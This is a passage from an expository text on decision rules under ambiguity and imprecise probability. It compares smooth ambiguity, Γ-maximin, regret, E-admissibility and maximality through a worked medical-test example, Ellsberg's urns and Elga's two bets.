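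In Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on "blue or green" to betting on "red or green". Epstein argues that they should show the same pattern for the labels, about which they know even less. The smooth model cannot allow this pattern, because it gives each label a definite probability. Preferring r to b then implies that r is more probable than b, while preferring "b or g" to "r or g" implies that b is more probable than r.

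This also threatens the separation of belief from attitude. Suppose the second urn instead has 90 balls, of which 30 have the label r, and you then learn that at least 20 have the label b and at least 20 the label g. Betting on b should now seem more attractive, because there is less ambiguity. But by symmetry, each label has a probability of 1/3 both before and after the news, so μ stays the same. In the model, only a change in φ can explain the difference, and φ was supposed to describe the person. Epstein concludes that economists cannot justify measuring φ in urn experiments and then using it to explain share prices.

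Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that Epstein's list of states leaves out the information that matters. They use a second urn with six balls, two of them labelled r, and apply μ to its five possible compositions. The chance of drawing b is then 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 or 0. If μ is symmetric, the average is 1/3, the same as the known chance of drawing r, but an agent with a concave φ dislikes the variation and prefers r. The chance of drawing blue from the first urn varies less, between 5/9 and 1/9, so the aversion is weaker there, as Epstein thought it should be. Learning that at least one ball is labelled b and at least one is labelled g rules out the two most extreme compositions, which changes μ but not φ.

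Epstein had anticipated this move and objected that if we can always add states, no choice between bets on the model could refute the theory. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the information given to the agent determines which states to include, and that experimenters can test the theory when both urns physically exist.

The reply does show that the model can produce the behaviour Epstein describes. But the model needs a precise distribution over the compositions of the second urn, just as the doctor needs one over false-positive rates. Blanchet and colleagues note that the credal set alone does not determine the smooth value, because the agent must also specify μ. The reply does not help an agent who has been told only two limits to do this.

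### Independent sources and small bets

Epstein's second thought experiment involves two urns, each containing 50 balls that are red or blue in unknown proportions. Two people who have never been in contact fill the urns. You can bet on red from the first urn, bet on red from the second, or let a fair coin choose between them. Epstein thinks the coin adds nothing for someone who cares only about hedging ambiguity, since both urns may be unfavourable.

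Klibanoff and colleagues think tossing a coin to choose between the bets spreads the agent's exposure across both urns. Suppose each urn is independently all red or all blue with equal probability, and winning has utility 1. Either bet alone has an expected utility of 0 or 1, with equal probability. The mixture has an expected utility of 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/4, and 1/2 with probability 1/2. An agent with a concave φ therefore prefers the mixture. Γ-maximin and the Hurwicz rule are indifferent, because the mixture has the same best and worst cases as either bet alone.

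The disagreement resembles the one about adding uncertain weights of evidence, where independent errors partly cancel but summing the limits does not account for this. Klibanoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Robin Cubitt, Gijs van de Kuilen and Sujoy Mukerji, who found evidence that ambiguity-averse people do value this kind of mixture. If an agent has good reason to think several sources of ambiguity are independent, ignoring their independence seems wasteful.

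The two approaches also differ over small bets. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the patient has the disease. After a "yes", a Γ-maximin agent with no other stake buys it only below 0.2 and sells it only above 0.8, however small the stakes. An agent with a smooth φ and an average probability of 0.32 will sell a small enough share of the ticket at any price above 0.32 because, as Dembo and colleagues explain, smooth ambiguity aversion affects choices in much the same way as extra risk aversion. Epstein cites experiments in which investors behave more as Γ-maximin predicts. Klibanoff and colleagues accept that such abrupt changes in behaviour may matter, but regard them as separate from the attitude to ambiguity.

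Both approaches evaluate an option under each model and then combine the results. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, reverse the order. Their agent assigns each option a single distribution over outcomes and then evaluates the option using that distribution. In an urn with 30 red balls and 60 blue or yellow ones, the agent might assign a probability of 0.25 to winning a bet on blue and 0.28 to winning a bet on yellow. These probabilities cannot come from one model of the urn, because they do not add up to 2/3. However, the agent no longer has to evaluate each bet under all 61 possible mixtures.

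### Penalising distant models

Γ-maximin gives full consideration to every distribution in the credal set and none to any distribution outside it. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replace this sharp boundary with a penalty. Their agent ranks options by

min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + c(p) }

The rule values an option by adding c(p) to its expected utility under each distribution p and taking the minimum over all distributions. The penalty c(p) is larger for distributions that the agent finds less credible, so an implausible distribution lowers the option's value only if its effect on expected utility is larger than the penalty. If c is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it, the rule is Γ-maximin.

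The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a penalty based on relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution p is from a reference distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x)/q(x) )

The penalty is θ × D(p‖q), where a small θ means that the agent has little trust in q. The minimisation then has an exact solution:

min over p of { E_p[u] + θ D(p‖q) } = −θ ln( E_q[ exp(−u/θ) ] )

*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) gives a short proof. Let p* be the distribution obtained by multiplying each q(x) by exp(−u(x)/θ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Substituting p* into the definitions shows that, for every p, the quantity in braces on the left equals the right-hand side plus θ D(p‖p*). The relative entropy D(p‖p*) is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is at p*.

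The right-hand side is also the smooth ambiguity formula with an exponential φ. If we apply the penalty to the doctor's distribution over false-positive rates, θ equals 1/k. With θ = 1, the worst distribution for waiting raises the probability of the strong test from 0.2 to 0.83. Waiting then has an expected utility of 2.50, and adding the penalty of 0.93 gives 3.43, as in the table above. For treating, the worst distribution lowers the same probability to less than 0.001. As with Γ-maximin, the rule evaluates each option under a different pessimistic view of the evidence.

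*Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) uses this link to solve an investment problem. It rewrites the problem as a minimum over second-order distributions, solves it for each distribution as an ordinary Bayesian would, and then looks for the worst distribution.

An agent may doubt the models themselves as well as the weights μ gives them. Formenti distinguishes ambiguity about which model in a set is correct from misspecification, where none of them is. The doctor's test, for example, might miss more than 20% of cases, and then no value of f would give the right probabilities. Hashidate studies a rule with two penalties, one for departing from each model and one for departing from the weights on the models. These penalties reduce to a single relative-entropy penalty only if their θs are equal, in which case the agent's ranking depends only on the average distribution.

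With both θs equal to 10, waiting is worth 4.1 and treating 2.3, whether the doctor averages over the whole range of f or knows that f is exactly 0.425. The doctor is therefore as cautious about a well-understood test as about an ambiguous one. Economists who replace the two penalties with one for convenience lose the distinction between ambiguity and ordinary risk.

The penalty rules also need a value for θ. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) shows how to measure θ from an agent's choices, but not what value the agent should use. Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing θ so that the worst-case distribution would be hard to distinguish from the reference distribution using the available data. This at least ties the amount of caution to the amount of evidence.

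### Combining a best estimate with the worst case

The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a simpler compromise in 1952, and Daniel Ellsberg proposed a similar one in 1961. The agent has a best estimate p₀ but does not fully trust it, and ranks options by

(1 − ε) × E_p₀[u(a)] + ε × lower expectation of a

Here ε, a number between 0 and 1, is the agent's distrust of the estimate. Unlike the Hurwicz rule, this compromise gives no special weight to the best case.

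If the doctor's best estimate after a "yes" is 0.32, treating is worth 3.2 − 1.2ε and waiting is worth 4.4 − 2.4ε. The doctor waits if ε is below about 0.58 and otherwise gives the mild treatment. With a best estimate of 0.425, the doctor treats if ε is below about 0.56 and otherwise gives the mild treatment. The choice between treating and waiting therefore still depends on the scale, but a doctor who distrusts the estimate enough does not need to choose a scale, because both lead to the mild treatment.

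The compromise is the same as Γ-maximin with a smaller credal set, in which the mixture (1 − ε)p₀ + εp replaces each distribution p in Γ. An option's expected utility under the mixture is (1 − ε) times its expected utility under p₀ plus ε times its expected utility under p. The first term does not depend on p, so the minimum occurs where the second is lowest, which gives the formula above. Statisticians call the new set a contaminated set, because each member mixes an impurity, p, into the best estimate, p₀. With p₀ = 0.32 and ε = 1/2, the range of 0.2 to 0.8 shrinks to 0.26 to 0.56. The lower expectations are then 2.6 for treating, 3.2 for waiting and 3 for the mild treatment.

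The expectations depend on when the agent does the mixing. Suppose the doctor uses ε = 1/2 before the test, mixing the even distribution over f with every other distribution over the same range. The average false-positive rate is between 0.24 and 0.61, and the probability of disease after a "yes" is between 0.25 and 0.46. The doctor still waits, but the lower expectation of waiting is 3.7 instead of 3.2.

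Hodges and Lehmann also had a version with a floor, in which the agent considers only options whose worst case is acceptable and picks the one with the highest expected utility under the best estimate. Suppose the doctor insists on a lower expectation of at least 3. Without randomising, only the mild treatment qualifies. If the doctor can randomise, treating with probability 1/6 and otherwise waiting also has a lower expectation of 3, and its expected utility at p = 0.32 is 4.2. A floor may be easier to justify than a value of ε, because a patient or a hospital can say what outcome they would find unacceptable.

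### Minimising the largest regret

Leonard Savage suggested in 1951 that an agent should look at how much worse an option could be than the alternatives, instead of how bad it could be in itself. For credal sets, Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*, define an option's largest regret as

max over b of max over p in Γ of E_p[u(b) − u(a)]

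where b is any other available option. Γ-minimax regret picks the option for which this is smallest. The doctor only has to check the ends of the range, because the gap between an option and the best alternative is always largest at one of them.

| Option after "yes" | Regret at p = 0.2 | Regret at p = 0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 6 |
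| Mild treatment | 5 − 3 = 2 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 5 |

The doctor treats. If randomising is possible, treating with probability 2/3 and otherwise waiting reduces the largest regret to 2.

These figures compare the doctor with someone who knows the false-positive rate but not whether the patient is sick. We could instead compare the doctor with someone who knows the patient's condition. The largest expected regrets would then be 4.8 for treating, 7.2 for waiting and 6.2 for the mild treatment. The ranking is the same here, but it can differ in other problems.

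One advantage of regret is that it doesn't depend on consequences the agent cannot affect. Suppose the disease lowers the patient's utility by an extra 5 units whatever the doctor does. The difference between any two options is unchanged, so every regret is too. But the lower expectations become 1 for treating, −2 for waiting and −1 for the mild treatment, so Γ-maximin now picks treating instead of the mild treatment.

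The rule's main weakness is that it depends on the menu, the list of available options. Suppose the doctor can also discharge the patient, with utility 9 if the patient is healthy and 0 if not. Discharging has an expected utility of 7.2 at p = 0.2 and 1.8 at p = 0.8.

| Option after "yes" | Largest regret without discharge | Largest regret with discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 3 | 5.2 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 |
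| Mild treatment | 5 | 5 |
| Discharge | not available | 6.2 |

The doctor now prefers the mild treatment to treating, although discharge has the largest regret. If the hospital forbids discharge, the doctor goes back to treating. This breaks the first of the Arrow–Hurwicz conditions, that adding or removing options should not change how an agent ranks the others. It also means someone who controls the menu can influence the decision by adding options that nobody will choose.

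Menu dependence makes some sense if others will later judge the doctor against everything the doctor could have done, because the menu then affects the consequences. When only the patient's health is at stake, it is hard to see why having the option to discharge should make treating worse than the mild treatment.

Nakharutai and colleagues use regret differently, to draw up a shortlist. The agent decides how many options to keep, then picks the set of that size with the smallest worst-case regret. To calculate this for a set, they find each member's largest regret relative to the excluded options and take the smallest of these figures. If the doctor keeps two options, the result is 1 for treating and waiting, 2 for treating and the mild treatment, and 5 for waiting and the mild treatment. The doctor therefore shortlists treating and waiting, and excludes the mild treatment, which Γ-maximin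 would choose.

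## Rules that rule options out without ranking the rest

The regret shortlist contains two options, treating and waiting, only because the doctor decided in advance to keep two. Under three other rules, the range of probabilities determines how many options remain. Each rule eliminates the options that fail a test and does not rank the rest, so the doctor may be left with one option or several.

### Three tests, from strict to lenient

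An option is E-admissible (the E stands for "expectation") if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set. Option a passes if

for some p in Γ, E_p[u(a)] ≥ E_p[u(b)] for every option b

Levi proposed E-admissibility in 1974, and Troffaes also cites Good's *Rational Decisions* for the idea. After a "yes", treating is best if p is above 0.4 and waiting is best if it is below, so both are E-admissible. The mild treatment is never best, so E-admissibility excludes it, although Γ-maximin picks it.

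An option is maximal if no other single option beats it under every distribution. Option a passes if

for every option b, E_p[u(a)] ≥ E_p[u(b)] for some p in Γ

Here p can be different for each rival. The mild treatment is better than treating if p is below 0.3 and better than waiting if p is above 0.6, so it is maximal. In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) explain the difference by treating the credal set as a committee of experts. An E-admissible option is the first choice of at least one expert. A maximal option only needs one supporter against each rival, who can be a different expert for each one.

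Peter Walley is the main advocate of maximality for credal sets. The economist Amartya Sen studied a similar distinction, between maximal and optimal options, for incomplete rankings in general. An option is maximal if no other option beats it, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other option. After a "yes", the doctor has three maximal options and no optimal one.

Interval dominance eliminates an option only if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. After a "yes", the highest lower expectation is 3 and no upper expectation is below 3, so all three options remain. The test ignores whether the expectations it compares occur at the same p. Suppose treating a day late is worth 1 less than treating at once, whether or not the patient is sick. The expectation for treating late then ranges from 1 to 7, which overlaps the range of 2 to 8 for treating at once,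 so interval dominance does not eliminate it. But treating late is worse than treating at once at every p, so it is not maximal.

It is easy to show how the tests nest:

- Every E-admissible option is maximal, because nothing beats it under the distribution that makes it best.
- Every maximal option survives interval dominance. If a rival's lowest expected utility were above the option's highest, the rival would beat it under every distribution.
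- Every Γ-maximax choice is E-admissible, so it passes all three tests.
- Every Γ-maximin choice is maximal if the credal set is closed. A rival that beat it under every distribution would also have a higher lower expectation, so Γ-maximin would have picked the rival.

If the doctor narrows the credal set, each of the three rules may eliminate more options but can never readmit one. Suppose the doctor learns that the false-positive rate is at most 0.4. Treating is now worth at least 3.33, so the mild treatment is no longer maximal. Γ-maximin can readmit an option, and here the same news changes its choice to treating, which it had previously ruled out. However, a test result can widen the range of probabilities and so lengthen the list of remaining options, as it did here, where only waiting was E-admissible before the test.

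Options that pass the same test need not be equally good. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* illustrates this with bets on a coin, and the doctor's options are another example. Suppose a new version of full treatment is worth 1 more than the old one in every case. The new version eliminates the old one, but waiting is still E-admissible. If the old version and waiting had been equally good, the new version would have been better than waiting.

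### Where the rules disagree

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, compares the rules using an example from Teddy Seidenfeld in which Γ-maximin and E-admissibility allow no option in common. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it does not, and a third option pays 0.4 for certain. The event has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Each bet's lowest expectation is 0.25, so Γ-maximin allows only the sure 0.4. But at every probability in that range, one of the bets has an expectation of at least 0.5, so E-admissibility allows both bets and excludes the sure 0.4. Maximality allows all three options.

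Troffaes's six bets on a coin separate all five rules. The probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7.

| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected payoff | Rules that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.8 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.2 to 2.88 | Γ-maximax, E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.7 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
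| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.3 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Γ-maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Bet 4 fails every test because its highest expected payoff is below the 2.35 that bet 5 guarantees. Bet 6 passes only interval dominance, because bet 1 has a higher expected payoff whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75.

Interval dominance is quick to calculate. With 100 options, it requires a lower and an upper expectation for each option, 200 in all, whereas maximality requires 9,900 pairwise comparisons. E-admissibility requires 100 linear programmes, each with an extra constraint for every option. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter, since it never removes an option that maximality or E-admissibility would keep.

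### What pairwise comparison misses

Maximality compares options two at a time, so it can keep an option that two rivals together make unnecessary. If the doctor can randomise, for example, the mixture of treating and waiting that guarantees 4 beats the mild treatment under every distribution, so the mild treatment is no longer maximal. Randomising also rules out Troffaes's bet 5, because taking bet 2 with probability 1/5 and bet 3 with probability 4/5 has a higher expected payoff, 2.4, whichever way the coin lands.

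Walley proved that if the agent can choose any mixture of the options, and the credal set is closed and convex, the maximal options are exactly the E-admissible ones. For finitely many states and options, this follows from the minimax theorem. If an option is not best under any distribution in the set, then under each distribution some other option has a higher expected utility. Because the set is closed, the largest such gain has a positive minimum across the distributions. By the minimax theorem, some mixture gains at least that minimum over the original option under every distribution, so the original option is not maximal.

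The proof needs a smallest gain, which may not exist if the credal set lacks part of its boundary. Schervish and colleagues construct an example with three states, whose probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet | 1 | 0 | 0 | p₁ |
| Gamble | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + p₂ − 2p₁ |

The agent knows that p₁ is at most 1/3 and that p₂ is at most 2p₁, or strictly less than 2p₁ if p₁ is 0.2 or less. The gamble is therefore never worth more than 0.2. It is worth exactly 0.2 only when p₂ = 2p₁, but then p₁ is above 0.2 and the bet is worth more, so the gamble is never best.

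Yet no option or mixture beats the gamble under every distribution. The sure thing sometimes ties with it. When p₁ is 0.1, for example, any mixture that includes some of the bet is worth less than 0.2, while the gamble's value can be as close to 0.2 as we like. The gamble is therefore maximal even though the agent can randomise.

Adding a distribution with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to the set makes the gamble E-admissible, because all three options are worth 0.2 under it. Every pairwise comparison comes out the same with or without this distribution, so E-admissibility does not reduce to preferences between pairs, even when the agent can randomise. This matters less in practice, because an agent will rarely have evidence about whether one boundary point belongs to the credal set.

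Γ-maximin is even cruder. Suppose the probability in Seidenfeld's example is above 0.4 and at most 0.75. The first bet is then better than the sure 0.4 under every distribution, but Γ-maximin treats the two as tied because the lower limit of the bet's expected utility is also 0.4.

### Should the doctor exclude the mild treatment?

If the doctor can randomise, E-admissibility and maximality both exclude the mild treatment. The dispute is about what to do when randomising is impossible or unacceptable.

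The main argument for E-admissibility is that no distribution the doctor considers possible would justify choosing the mild treatment. Also, no mixture can be better than an E-admissible option under every distribution, because under the distribution where that option is best, a mixture is an average of options that are no better.

Bradley prefers maximality, partly because of a principle called union consistency. Under this principle, if you are willing to order steak from a menu of steak and fish, and from a menu of steak and chicken, you should be willing to order it when all three are available. E-admissibility violates this principle. The mild treatment is E-admissible when the only alternative is treating, because it is better when p is below 0.3, and it is also E-admissible when the only alternative is waiting. But it is not E-admissible when both alternatives are available. Maximality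 always satisfies the principle, because an option that survives comparison with each rival separately also survives when all the rivals are available.

Bradley also sees no reason why a choice among available options should depend on unavailable mixtures. This seems right for a doctor who cannot randomise. The doctor knows that either treating or waiting would be better than the mild treatment, but not which, and each could turn out to be worth only 2. Excluding the mild treatment because randomising would be a better hedge would leave the doctor without a hedge.

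However, union consistency may be too strong a requirement under ambiguity. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) argues that agents should aim for robust choices, and that which choices are robust depends on the alternatives. On this view, an agent can violate standard consistency conditions and still be rational.

Maximality and E-admissibility also share a weakness. Bradley compares two bets on a coin whose bias is completely unknown. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a penny whatever happens. The ten-toss bet is clearly worse unless the coin almost always or almost never lands heads. But it is a penny better if the coin always lands tails, so it is both maximal and E-admissible, and Γ-maximin even prefers it. Minimax regret rejects it because choosing it could cost about 69p in expected payoff, whereas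 choosing the single-toss bet could cost at most a penny.

Bradley concludes that being maximal is necessary but not sufficient for a rational choice. An agent can then use maximality to reject options without endorsing every option that remains.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues that rules of this kind permit too much. He describes an agent who gives a hypothesis H a probability between 0.1 and 0.8. Someone offers the agent bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. The agent cares only about money, knows in advance that both offers are coming, and learns nothing about H in between.

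| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at 0.1 | Expected value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent with a precise probability accepts A if that probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so the agent always accepts at least one. But E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all permit an agent with imprecise probabilities to refuse A and then B, giving up a certain gain of 5 from accepting both. Elga thinks this is obviously irrational and concludes that a perfectly rational agent must have precise probabilities.

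Levi accepted this consequence of his rule. He thought an agent has no duty to make two separate decisions as if both relied on the same distribution. Elga admits he has no further argument against someone who holds this view.

Levi's position is harder to defend if someone offers the agent the other side of each bet. On the first bet, the agent would then win 10 if H is true and lose 15 if not. On the second, the agent would lose 15 if H is true and win 10 if not. Accepting the first is best if the probability of H is 0.8, and accepting the second is best if it is 0.1, so E-admissibility permits the agent to accept both, for a certain loss of 5. Schervish and colleagues prove that none of the rules they compare can lead to a sure loss, but their proof covers only bets that the agent is required to accept. Such bets have a positive expected value under every distribution, so their sum does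 too and cannot lose money in every state.

Elga considers and rejects several ways of repairing the permissive rules:

- The agent's range might narrow to fit each choice, so that refusing A leaves only probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8. The agent would then accept B. But this would mean that putting on a raincoat should make you more confident that it will rain.
- The agent might form a plan to accept B on refusing A. But accepting B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered A earlier, so it is unclear why an agent who cares only about money should stick to the plan.
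- Each refusal might be rational on its own while the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga objects that this also makes what rationality requires depend on an earlier offer that no longer matters to the agent.

Some philosophers, known as resolute choice theorists, would reject the second objection, because they think rational agents sometimes have to follow their plans.

Elga also rejects betting according to the middle of the range, here 0.45. If the evidence is too vague to support a precise probability, it is odd for it to support precise betting odds.

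The argument does not work against Γ-maximin if the agent looks ahead, though Elga originally thought it also worked against that rule in many cases. A Γ-maximin agent who had accepted A would accept B, because holding both bets guarantees 5, while A alone could have an expected value of −5. An agent who had refused A would refuse B, which could have an expected value of −7.5. The first decision is therefore a choice between both bets and neither, and the agent accepts both. Elga accepts this point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Seidenfeld had pressed it in correspondence, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made it independently. Elga adds that the rule has other drawbacks, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid information.

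In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves a more general version. Suppose the agent is certain that it will choose rationally later, that its beliefs about H will not change, and that it will remember its first choice. Then a Γ-maximin agent never refuses both bets, whatever its range of probabilities. Agents that follow E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance may still refuse both. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) explains why looking ahead doesn't help them. Their rules allow them to accept or refuse B whatever they did about A, so they cannot predict from their rule which they will do.

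Bradley and Steele also argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Mahtani objects that such agents will bet in unstable and unpredictable ways, which undermines any reply that relies on foresight. How strong this objection is depends on how well agents know their own limits and decision rule. An agent who applies Γ-maximin with fixed limits can predict its own bets, but few people have limits as definite as 0.1 and 0.8.

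Elga's argument therefore shows that the permissive rules need supplementing when decisions are connected, but not that probabilities must be precise. If the agent could choose a complete plan at the start, all three rules would forbid refusing both bets, because accepting both is better by 5 under every distribution. Whether the agent should then follow the plan is a separate problem.

### Choosing from what remains

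After a "yes", E-admissibility leaves the doctor with two options, treating and waiting. In the second stage of Levi's theory, the agent compares the E-admissible options by how secure they are. If security means the lower expectation, the doctor's options tie at 2. If it means the worst possible outcome, the doctor waits, because waiting is worth at least 1 and treating could be worth 0.

The second stage creates a new problem, which Bradley credits Seidenfeld with pointing out. Suppose the false-positive rate is at most 0.7, so treating has a lower expectation of 2.22, and suppose an option's security is its lower expectation.

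| Available options | E-admissible options | Most secure of these |
|---|---|---|
| Treat, mild treatment | Both | Mild treatment (3 against 2.22) |
| Treat, wait, mild treatment | Treat, wait | Treat (2.22 against 2) |

Adding the option to wait makes the doctor switch from the mild treatment to treating, even though the doctor doesn't choose to wait. Minimax regret caused a similar reversal when the doctor could discharge the patient. Applying the worst-case test only to the maximal options would avoid the reversal. But if the credal set is closed, every Γ-maximin choice is already maximal, so narrowing the options first would do little except break ties.

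Jansen and colleagues suggest measuring how close a maximal option comes to being E-admissible. For each rival, the agent finds a distribution under which the option is at least as good, keeping these distributions as close together as possible. If the option is at least as good as every rival under a single distribution, it is E-admissible. The mild treatment is at least as good as treating only if p is at most 0.3, and at least as good as waiting only if p is at least 0.6, so its distance is 0.3. An agent can set a limit on this distance, and different limits give a range of rules between E-admissibility and maximality.

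They apply the measure to a version of Seidenfeld's example in which the event has a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. A fourth option pays 0.6 if the event happens and about 0.31 if it does not. This option ties with the sure 0.4 under Γ-maximin, and neither is E-admissible. But its distance is about 0.09, compared with 0.3 for the sure 0.4, which is a reason to prefer the fourth option.

For each E-admissible option, Jansen and colleagues measure the size of the set of distributions under which it is best. One measure is the greatest distance between two distributions in that set. With more than two states, the set can be long but very thin, so they also measure the largest regular shape that fits inside it.

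Treating is best from p = 0.4 to p = 0.8, a length of 0.4, while waiting is best from 0.2 to 0.4, a length of 0.2, so comparing lengths favours treating. But if the doctor measures the same sets by false-positive rate, treating is best from 0.05 to 0.3 and waiting from 0.3 to 0.8. Waiting's range is now twice as long, so the comparison favours waiting. The answer depends on the scale, as it does with the "even" distributions.

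## Arguments for and against deciding by extreme cases

After a "yes", the elimination tests leave the doctor with at least two options. Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and the Hurwicz rule settle the choice using only the ends of each option's range. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is reasonable even for a single choice, leaving aside questions about sticking to plans or refusing information.

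### Ellsberg's urns

Take the urn from Cheng's updating example, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball. In *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg describes four bets on its colour:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33.3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 to $66.7 |
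| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33.3 to $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.7 |

Most people prefer I to II, and IV to III. Suppose such a person gives black a probability b. Preferring I to II means that b is less than 1/3, because red has a probability of 1/3. Bets III and IV both win on yellow, so preferring IV to III means that black is more probable than red, and b is more than 1/3. No single probability distribution fits both preferences, however the person values money.

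Γ-maximin fits the choices of I over II and IV over III, because the lower expectation is $33.3 for I and $0 for II, and $66.7 for IV and $33.3 for III. The Hurwicz rule gives the same choices if α is above 1/2. Γ-maximax gives the opposite choices, II and III, and no single distribution fits those either.

Ellsberg writes that none of the familiar criteria, including minimax, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret, matches the usual preferences. This is true of the versions that ignore probabilities. They rank Bets I and II equally because both have a worst outcome of $0 and a best outcome of $100. To explain the preference for I, a rule has to use the fact that exactly 30 balls are red. Minimax regret ranks the bets equally even when it uses this fact, because choosing either bet over the other could reduce the expected payoff by up to $33.33.

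Ellsberg also described a simpler case with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability distribution fits this preference, because red and black would both need a probability below 1/2 in the second urn.

These preferences are not incoherent in the way that circular preferences are. In a version by Dembo and colleagues, a buyer chooses among securities that each pay out in one of three states, and knows only that the second state has a probability of 1/3. The buyer takes more of the second security than of any other, although the first is cheaper, and does the same when the prices of the first and third are swapped. No single probability distribution fits both purchases, because the first and third states would each need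 a probability below 1/3, but their probabilities must add up to 2/3. However, the buyer could not have afforded either purchase at the other's prices, so the buyer never chooses one over the other and then does the reverse. A Γ-maximin agent could make both purchases.

The urns therefore support caution about ambiguity if we think the usual preferences are reasonable. They give less support to deciding by the worst case alone, because smooth ambiguity aversion and the compromise between a best estimate and the worst case also fit those preferences.

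### Independence and Raiffa's coin

The usual preferences violate the "sure-thing principle", which Leonard Savage made central to expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states it roughly as follows: if two options have the same outcome whenever an event doesn't happen, a preference between them should depend only on their outcomes when it does. Bets I and II both pay $0 on yellow. If we change that payoff to $100 in both, we get III and IV, so someone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

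The corresponding principle for lotteries is independence. If you prefer a to b, you should also prefer a lottery between a and c to a lottery between b and c with the same chances. The doctor violates independence. After a "yes", the doctor follows Γ-maximin and prefers the mild treatment, whose lower expectation is 3, to treating, whose lower expectation is 2. Now suppose a fair coin will select waiting if it lands heads, so the doctor only has to decide what to do on tails.

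| On tails | Expected utility at p = 0.2 | Expected utility at p = 0.8 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Mild treatment | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The doctor now prefers treating on tails, because treating hedges against the worst case for waiting and the mild treatment does not.

Γ-maximax violates independence for a similar reason. It ranks waiting, worth up to 5, above a sure 4. But if the coin selects treating on heads, it ranks the sure 4 above waiting on tails, because the lottery with the sure 4 is worth up to 6 and the lottery with waiting is worth only 5. The Hurwicz rule also violates independence, except in special cases such as an α of 1/2 with only two states.

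Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that, in the two-urn case, you can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. You then have a 1/2 chance of winning from the second urn, whatever it contains, so you have no reason to pay extra for the first. Γ-maximin gives the same result if the contents of the second urn don't depend on the toss.

Raiffa also combined Ellsberg's four bets into two packages, each decided by a coin toss. The first gives you bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, and the second gives you bet II on heads and bet III on tails. If you have the usual preferences, you like the first package better however the coin lands. But whatever colour ball is drawn, both packages give a 1/2 chance of $100, so there seems to be no reason to prefer one to the other.

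A Γ-maximin agent's answer depends on whether the agent imagines that Nature chooses the contents of the urn before or after the coin toss. If Nature chooses before the toss, both packages have a lower expectation of $50, so the agent is indifferent between them but has to accept that a package can be worth more than the average of its parts. If Nature can choose after the toss, the first package is still worth $50, but the second is worth only $16.7, the average of $0 and $33.3. The agent then respects independence for coin tosses but values identical chances differently.

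The first answer is better. Bets II and III depend on the unknown proportions in opposite ways, so the ambiguity cancels when the coin combines them. An agent who dislikes ambiguity has good reason to value this cancellation, and only someone who already accepts independence has to regard that preference as a mistake. Raiffa's argument still shows that someone who can choose a colour by tossing a coin can avoid the ambiguity without paying anything.

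### The Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms

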